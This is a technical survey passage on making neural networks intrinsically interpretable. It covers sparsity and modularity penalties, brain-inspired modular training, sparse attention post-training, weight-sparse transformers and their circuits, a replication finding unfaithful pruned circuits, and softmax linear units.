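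Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. Most interpretability proxies have no clear threshold, since nobody knows how many active connections a readable model can have. But developers know roughly how much performance they are willing to lose, so it makes sense to put the limit on the task loss and minimize the proxy.

### What the proxies reward

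A penalty on activations, such as the sum of their absolute values, rewards a model for using few neurons on each token. This leaves less to inspect, but each neuron can still have many meanings. If each concept activates a different pair of neurons, 100 neurons can represent 4,950 concepts, and each neuron takes part in 99 of them. Weak activations can also carry information. Barez and colleagues describe how, in models with softmax linear units, which make neurons compete, a later normalisation step can amplify weak activations that still mix many features.

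Developers can instead reward a model for having few connections, so that each neuron takes input from few others and a circuit has fewer edges to trace. The number of nonzero weights has no useful gradient, so weight-sparse training keeps only the largest weights after each step. A more common choice is an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, but this penalty can fall without removing any connections. For example, in a transformer that normalises the residual stream before every layer and before the output, halving all the weights and biases that write to the stream has almost no effect on the predictions but halves those weights' contribution to the penalty.

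Actually removing connections doesn't guarantee that a network will be easy to interpret either. Nainani (2024) warns in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that training may make a network so sparse that all its remaining neurons are polysemantic.

Modularity scores are high when neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Researchers could then study one group at a time. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that small networks trained for a better score lost little accuracy. But the score is calculated from the weights alone, so a group can score well without a recognisable function. In one control experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pruning (deleting small weights) improved the score, but only to the level of a random network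 with the same distribution of weights. A modularity score therefore means little without a comparison to shuffled weights.

Short wiring is a related proxy. The developer gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes longer connections more, which encourages neurons that exchange a lot of information to sit close together. This makes the network easier to draw. However, the positions are arbitrary, and swapping two neurons along with all their connections can lower the penalty without changing what the network computes.

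Unlike these four proxies, agreement with human-labelled concepts refers to meaning, because it trains chosen units to predict labels such as "sports" for each piece of text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 33,000 concepts. An automatic annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens, which was too much text for people to label. In tests on models of increasing size, the concepts caused a small loss in performance for a given amount of compute, and this loss did not grow with scale.

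A unit can match its label and still mislead people if it also carries other information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. For example, a "sports" unit might also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues point out that the calculated effect of changing the unit would still be correct, but the label would only partly explain that effect.

A fixed list of concepts also leaves things out, so many of these models have an extra channel for unlabelled information. The model may then rely heavily on that channel for its predictions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to train the channel to contain no information about the labelled concepts. This makes the labelled units harder to bypass, but a behaviour that nobody labelled would still end up in the unlabelled channel.

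### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned short wiring into a training method. They were inspired by brains, where long connections take up space and energy. In an ordinary network, the neurons in a layer have no positions, so a distant connection costs no more than a near one. Brain-inspired modular training changes this in three steps:

1. Place the neurons on a plane, with each layer in a row.
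2. Add a penalty for each connection, equal to its length times the absolute value of its weight.
3. Every 200 training steps or so, take the neurons with the largest total weights and swap each with another in its layer if this shortens the wiring.

With $w_{ijk}$ for the weight between neuron $j$ in one layer and neuron $k$ in the next, and $d_{ijk}$ for its length, the loss is

$$L + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,j} y_*|b_{ij}|\Big), \qquad d_{ijk} = A\,|x_{i-1,j}-x_{i,k}| + y_*$$

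where $x$ is a neuron's horizontal position, $y_*$ the distance between layers, $b_{ij}$ a bias, and $A$ sets how much horizontal distance matters. Take $A=2$ and $y_*=0.5$, the values used in several of the experiments. A weight of 0.5 between neurons 0.8 apart costs 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05, but only 0.25 if one neuron is directly above the other. Setting $A$ to zero gives an ordinary L1 penalty.

The method includes swaps because gradient descent changes weights gradually and can get stuck. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applies the method to recurrent networks, explains that without swaps, a network that already performs well with long connections would tend to keep them.

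Liu and colleagues tested the method on tasks small enough to run on a laptop processor in two hours or less.

| Task | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | loss 0.0058 | loss 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared parts | loss 0.000011 | loss 0.000085 |
| Formula built in stages | loss 0.00012 | loss 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | 100% | 100% |
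| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from an example in the input | loss 0.000072 | loss 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the classification tasks, but the loss on the formula built in stages rose elevenfold, although it stayed small.

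Some of the resulting diagrams show the structure of the task. The network split into two separate halves when computing two formulas that use different inputs. For addition modulo 59, it formed three modules, which the researchers compare to voters. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the modules depend heavily on one another.

The small transformer trained on linear regression was harder to interpret. Its active neurons were easy to see, but no single neuron fully determined the slope the model had to infer. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. The diagrams also vary between runs. In the addition task, adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the final network, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places.

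Nainani tested whether the method helps automated circuit search. He trained digit classifiers in several ways, used activation patching to find circuits that detect circles and straight lines, and measured how far each circuit's logits were from the full network's.

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Connections absent from circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
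| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| L1 with length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% |
| Full method, with swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

The L1 penalty accounts for most of the improvement, so these results support sparsity more than spatial layout. For straight lines, the full method's advantage over L1 is well within the margin of error. The search for circles took 94 seconds, compared with 95 for the unpenalised network. Training with swaps needed about one and a half times as much memory and far more time.

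Liu and colleagues said it was unclear whether the method would work on larger problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning and adds ways to detect the modules automatically, since people can't inspect a large network by eye.

### Sparse attention post-training

A method published in December 2025, and later revised, applies the constrained form to language models that have already been trained. It adapts a technique from SPARTAN, a model that predicts how scenes made up of objects change. In ordinary attention, every earlier token gets at least a little weight. Sparse attention post-training adds a gate $g_{t,s}$, which is either 0 or 1, to each connection. With $A_{t,s}$ for the usual attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, and $v_s$ for the value vector, the head computes

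$$o_t = \sum_{s\le t} g_{t,s}\,A_{t,s}\,v_s$$

A gate of 0 stops that head from moving any information from position $s$ to position $t$. During training, each gate opens at random with a learned probability. A technique called the Gumbel-softmax approximates this on-off choice with a smooth function, so that gradients can pass through it. The objective is

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\min_\theta\; \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|g_\ell| + \lambda\,(L-\tau)$$

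where $|g_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the next-token loss.

The original version covered models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the revision added OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers retrained GPT-2 for 1.2 million steps with a loss limit of 3.5, and OLMo for 400,000 steps with a limit of 2.29. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

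Only about 0.4% of the attention connections remained, and the researchers report that the models kept their original pretraining loss. More precisely, the method holds the loss near a chosen limit, so any increase depends on how far that limit is above the starting loss. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

For a 512-token passage, the length used for OLMo, 0.4% is about one connection per token in each head. For an 8,192-token passage, the same share is about 16 per token. The researchers tried that length with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, training a sparse and a dense version on the same extra data. On two tests of finding information in a long text, the sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, and the dense one scored 91.8% and 92.5%. They call these results preliminary, and many current models handle much longer inputs.

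A toy example shows why fewer connections can help. The researchers trained four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits it has to add, then to any carry. The dense model also gets the sum right, but its attention is spread so widely that this procedure is hard to see.

In the language models, they used patching to rank heads and connections, then counted how many they needed to reproduce 90% of the logit difference. On tasks such as identifying indirect objects and choosing a later year, the sparse models needed fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The drop in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits than the drop in connections, because the method removes no heads but leaves the whole model with about 250 times fewer connections.

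Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to trace. In a dense model, many heads may carry influence from one feature to another. Closing most of the gates leaves far fewer routes to check, but researchers still have to explain why a particular gate opened.

Retraining a model to be sparse changes its circuits as well as simplifying them. In GPT-2, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. For individual connections, the overlap was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. An explanation of the sparse model is therefore an unreliable guide to the original. To benefit from the clearer circuits, a developer would have to deploy the sparse version, and an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour in the original could not assume the behaviour had survived retraining.

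### Obstacles at scale

Tuning is a serious obstacle because a failed run of a large model wastes a lot of compute. Penalty weights transfer badly even between small tasks. Liu and colleagues raised the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 and back for their formulas, but used values 100 times as large for modular addition. They also had to choose the spacing of the neurons and how often to swap them.

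A constrained method replaces the penalty weight with a loss limit, which is easier to choose, but it adds a step size $\eta$. The step size seems to need less precise tuning than the penalty weight. In a small classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, while none of the same 20 values did when used as the penalty weight, though a finer search might have found one that worked.

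Optimisation can also become unstable, because $\lambda$ and the model's weights change in response to each other. If the loss is too high, $\lambda$ grows until the loss drops below the limit. By then $\lambda$ may be so large that training overshoots, and both $\lambda$ and the loss can oscillate. On the $\cos x$ problem, the simple version of the method never settles, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in $\lambda$. Noise makes this worse, since each update estimates the loss from a small batch of data. Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically can also help training recover. When OLMo's loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, the pressure towards sparsity eased and the model recovered.

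Developers have little reason to accept these difficulties on current hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Sparse attention post-training needed a custom GPU program, which still ran slightly less efficiently than a standard fast implementation of dense attention. The program computes the gates as well as the usual attention scores, so closing 99.6% of the connections doesn't remove 99.6% of the work. Weight-sparse training also takes substantially more compute than ordinary training.

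Finally, researchers have no agreed way to measure whether these methods make a model easier to understand. Nainani uses the size and accuracy of circuits, while Madsen and colleagues use measures such as how well the model predicts its concept labels. Their measures improve as models grow, but training directly rewards some of what they measure. A fairer comparison would use a test that none of the methods trains on. For example, researchers could give people equal time with each model and ask them to predict the effects of new interventions. Until such a test exists, developers can measure how much a method increases task loss, but they can't tell how much easier it makes the model to understand.

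## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

Weight-sparse training sets most of a model's weights to exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), and some of the models' circuits were simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. These models need far more compute than dense models of similar ability. A later replication also found that the search for circuits can return misleading ones.

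*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that setting most weights to zero guarantees that most parts of a model don't interact. This removes the accidental connections that make it hard to read a circuit from an ordinary model's weights. The activation sparsity of an SAE, by contrast, makes each feature active only occasionally but lets it connect to any number of others.

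### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The training data was Python code written by OpenAI's own models: 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
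2. In each weight matrix, keep the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

With $\Delta W$ for the ordinary update, the new weights are

$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_{ij}+\Delta W_{ij} & \text{if its absolute value is among the } k \text{ largest in the matrix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A zero weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. $k$ starts at the total number of weights and falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights ends up nonzero. As an exception to the rule, each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop doing anything.

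This method sets the number of nonzero weights directly, unlike an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising a smooth estimate of that number, but the resulting models made slightly worse predictions.

The models' activations are also mildly sparse. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, the models keep only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size.

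One part of the model stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of consecutive tokens. The model adds the current token's scores directly to its output. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in the smaller models. Each entry is easy to interpret because it is the amount by which one token raises the score of another immediately after it. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to memorise these pairs.

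### Pruning the model for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to continue a loop with `in` if it began with `for`, or with a colon if it began with `while`. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=` after the variable's name.

The circuits have much smaller parts than the heads and MLP layers in earlier work. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. To find a circuit, the program learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node and replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

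$$H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\,\mu_i$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_i$ is the node's average activation on ordinary training text. Nodes with $H(\tau_i)=0$ are therefore mean-ablated. As in Edge Pruning, training changes only the masks, here to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{task}} + c\sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

which adds a charge $c$ for every node kept. A step function has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. At the end it selects the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

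The same masks apply to every prompt and position, so the circuit describes the task in general, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Tuning the search for one model takes 256 pruning runs per task, or 5,120 runs for all 20 tasks.

### The string-closing circuit

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, so after `print("Circuits` the model should produce `")` and not `')`. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues show all of them.

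| Edges | From | To | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | residual channel 207 | neuron 863 | responds to double quotes |
| 1 | residual channel 205 | neuron 2790 | responds to single quotes |
| 2 | both neurons | residual channel 985 | positive at either kind of opening quote |
| 2 | both neurons | residual channel 460 | positive at a double quote, negative at a single one |
| 1 | channel 985 | a key channel in head 82 | tells the head where the quote is |
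| 1 | channel 460 | a value channel in head 82 | tells the head which kind it is |
| 1 | the value channel | residual channel 83 | favours the matching closing token |

The nodes are four reads from residual channels, three writes to residual channels, two neurons in the first MLP layer, and one channel each for the head's query, key and value. The head is in a later attention layer.

The query is the same at every position, so the head attends to whichever position has a large key. Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The quote then receives $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95%, of the attention. If the value is +1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and close to 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95. With 200 other tokens, the output would shrink to about ±0.67 but keep its sign, so the model would still give the right kind of quote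 a higher probability than the wrong kind.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes by hand and checked their descriptions by patching activations. They tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value on ordinary code. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

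The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. A researcher might therefore be able to trace this mechanism from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. Some of the nodes have the same meaning on ordinary code as in the task, but others respond to additional things.

### A failure predicted from the bracket circuit

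Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. Three residual channels mark each opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages this signal over the whole context and writes the result to channel 1249. The average serves as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the estimate as its query. If the estimate is high enough, the head promotes `]]`.

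If the context has $n$ tokens and $b$ of them are opening brackets, the estimate is proportional to $b/n$. Suppose the threshold is at $b/n = 0.13$. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has a ratio of 0.1 and a nested list with two has a ratio of 0.2, so the circuit distinguishes them. But if the nested list continues to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its ratio also falls to 0.1, and the circuit predicts `]`.

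The explanation therefore predicts two kinds of mistake. The model should close a flat list with `]]` when an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket, and it should close a long nested list with `]`. Gao and colleagues observed both. They confirmed the failure on long lists in the unpruned model and found that it varied with the strength of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

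The researchers used the circuit to predict that the full model would fail on a kind of input they had not used to find the circuit, so the failure is good evidence for the explanation. Dense models fail too, but this is weaker evidence that they count brackets in the same way, since other mechanisms could also have trouble with long lists.

This circuit was much harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out 59 attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to make up for parts they considered redundant. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without a task to guide the search. They only partly explained the circuit for tracking a variable's type.

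### Smaller circuits, within a limit

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The nine-edge circuit is not typical, since average circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges across models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

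At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both, because training has more places to put the same number of connections. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger, without improving the trade-off.

These results suggest making models both larger and sparser. But Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Even GPT-2 small, from 2019, has more than 100 million weights. More capable models may also need circuits too large for a person to follow, or perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

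In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (2025) doubts that anyone will use the method to train frontier models. The main goal is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

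### Why sparse models take so much compute

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues give the hardware reasons in an appendix. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the Tensor Cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion.

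A program that skips scattered zeros generally has to run on units slower than Tensor Cores. If arithmetic were the only work, it would still be faster than multiplying every weight on Tensor Cores once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time, and the researchers saw an advantage only below 1%. Tensor Cores can also skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with two in every group of four weights, but this makes multiplication at most twice as fast.

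Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. The method needs a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep, and computing these gradients means multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and attempts to discard most of them made training worse. A training step therefore takes roughly as much computation as one for a dense model with the same total number of weights, even though the sparse model performs like a much smaller one.

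Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the penalty considerably. But even a chip designed for scattered zeros would need extra wiring to route each number separately, so they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones. They are more hopeful about combining weight sparsity with mixture-of-experts models. Sakana AI reports in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that its software made billion-parameter models more than 20% faster by skipping scattered zeros, though in the activations rather than the weights.

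### Bridges to a dense model

An explanation of a sparse model doesn't directly explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model to compute in parallel with an existing dense one, and connected the two with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates dense activations $h_i^d$ into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates sparse activations $h_i^s$ back.

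Besides the usual next-token loss, training penalises errors in these translations. It also penalises two kinds of hybrid run, which start in one model and finish in the other:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's own prediction, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ run the rest of the sparse and dense models, respectively, from step $i$. If two four-layer models correspond at all eight steps, a run should be able to switch between them in any of $2^8=256$ ways. The researchers trained only on runs with a single switch.

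They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. In the string task, the dense model was given a string that opened with a double quote, and they shifted the sparse channel for quote type towards "single". The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In another task, a channel marked lines that should end in a colon, such as those that begin with `while`. Shifting it made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

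The sparse model can therefore help find directions that influence the dense model's output. However, the researchers selected one promising channel for each of two simple tasks, and these tests don't show that the channels are connected in the same way in both models. The researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, because bridging a frontier model across all its training data would take too much compute.

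### A replication finds misleading circuits

Jacob Drori repeated the work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* in February 2026, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained models on simple English stories and gave them three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and choosing between a question mark and a period. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

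Further tests showed that some of the pruned circuits misrepresented the full model. In one test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the "right" answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real task needed about 10 nodes to perform similarly. Pruning never changes the weights, but choosing which nodes to remove can create new behaviour. There are about $4\times10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000.

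Pruning also changed how some parts worked. In the full model, one head attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still gives the right pronoun because it keeps only value channels that respond strongly to names. Another node detects questions in the pruned model but not in the full one.

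Some circuits failed on new sentences that the full model usually completed correctly. The indirect-object prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", followed by "him" or "her". In every prompt used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get these prompts right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the one that doesn't match the second. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

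Layer normalisation can make a circuit appear to need fewer nodes than it does, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and so lowers the number that normalisation divides it by. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and normalisation divides their total of 2 by 10, giving a signal of 0.2. If pruning leaves only two of these nodes, their total falls to 0.2. But if the divisor also falls to 1, the normalised signal is still 0.2, and the circuit appears to need only a tenth of the nodes.

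Drori closed this loophole by using the full model's divisors in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger. They generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

### Pruning and training have different faults

Drori's findings are about the pruning method, and he says they reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A model could have clear circuits that pruning fails to find. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size was also measured using pruning, so researchers would need to measure it again with a more faithful method.

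Some of the faults may come from Drori's choice of ablation. He replaced removed activations with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. He later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 extra nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit predicted how the full model would behave on new prompts, a test that many of Drori's circuits would fail.

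Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which checks what information each part carries. In early tests, preserving performance was much harder when they replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text instead of averages. They still prefer averages to patching between paired prompts because patching would miss, for example, the nodes that copy a variable name both prompts use.

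Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to optimise it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Researchers working on parameter decomposition suggest a different change to the search, which currently removes every node outside the circuit and so can leave out groups of nodes whose effects happen to cancel. It could instead remove a random subset of the outside nodes, or the subset that does the most damage, and require the circuit to work each time. The search would have to choose the most damaging subset for a whole batch of prompts, because choosing one for each prompt could exploit noise and make even a faithful circuit fail.

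Better pruning would not reduce the compute needed to train the models or remove their remaining polysemanticity. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in more complex tasks are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. They suspect wider models would help, but a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model.

### Explaining individual weights

Another way to test whether weight-sparse training makes models clearer is to avoid tasks and pruned circuits altogether. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. For each weight in a random sample from the MLP layers, they did the following:

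1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the prediction changes at every position in a body of text.
2. Show the most affected passages to a language model, and ask it for a short Python function that identifies where the weight matters.
3. Generate 100 such functions and keep the one with the best score.

Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the original prediction loss and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. For a function $f$, let $\mathrm{CE}_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where $f$ is true, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where $f$ is false. The score is the smaller of

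$$1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If the weight works only where the function is true, the loss is 2.02, and if it works only elsewhere, the loss is 2.09. The two quantities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. The function must also be false at at least half of the positions, because a function that is always true would get 1 on the first measure.

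The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, passing required a reliably high average score over ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
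| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the higher figures from the single new sample. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. The dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so few of them have much effect alone. Its low rate therefore doesn't mean that its computation has no clear explanation. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

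Individual weights can reveal more than a neuron's label. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "said", and some of its input weights respond to these verbs. Others respond to "thought" and "believed" and push the neuron the opposite way. In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights respond to numbers with different digit counts.

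The functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of them check only one or two tokens, so they can miss a clear role. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the score of a closing quote while a string is still open. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one also given the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the functions, although sparse transformers always did better than dense ones.

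Other researchers can examine the same Python model through a public viewer that Lin, Chanin and Hanna released with OpenAI in April (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). The viewer labels positive and negative activations separately because they can mean different things. For example, one neuron is most positive on `for` and most negative on `sorted`. Lin and colleagues warn that the labels are not yet fully validated.

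### Making an existing model sparse

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways around the cost of training: more efficient methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take the second approach. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

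$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW-hAB\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K$$

Here $h$ is an activation from a small sample of text, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. Column $i$ of $A$ determines which inputs unit $i$ reads, and row $i$ of $B$ determines where it writes. Researchers can ablate each unit separately, as they would a feature in a transcoder. The program alternates between improving $A$ and improving $B$ because finding the best pair exactly is NP-hard.

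Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse replacements totaling 26.8 million nonzero weights, and left the dense embeddings and output layer unchanged. Errors built up across the layers, and the prediction loss was 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch at the same sparsity reached 3.45 but needed 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the converted model.

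The token count leaves out the original training of GPT-2, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a model that already exists. But about 32% of the weights in the core remain nonzero, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a converted model can have circuits as simple as the string-closing one. Retraining may also change how the model works, even if it predicts as well as before.

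On two of four tasks, circuits in the converted model were about as small as those in the model trained from scratch. On the other two, ablating the converted model's circuits damaged performance, while ablating those of the model trained from scratch did little or no damage. In a separate test on a single matrix, exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges than the sparse factorisation, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

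In the largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix with a sparse one. The sparse matrix needed fewer edges than a transcoder for the same effect on the tasks, and far less data to fit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies sparse attention post-training to every attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but leaves the weights dense. Converting all the matrices of a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B would show whether errors still build up across its layers and how much retraining is needed to correct them.

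## Architectures built from readable units

A weight-sparse transformer has the same kinds of layers as an ordinary one but far fewer connections. Other researchers have changed what the layers compute, so that each neuron, expert or output concept is more likely to have one meaning. Several of these designs lose little performance, and Guide Labs has trained one with 8 billion parameters. But so far, readable units have led to readable circuits only in very small models.

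### The softmax linear unit

An MLP layer normally applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced this with a function that makes neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x * \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. An input much larger than the others keeps nearly all of its value, while inputs spread evenly over many neurons shrink. With four neurons, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore has a stronger effect if training assigns it to a single neuron.

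On its own, this change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation immediately after it, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then did as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

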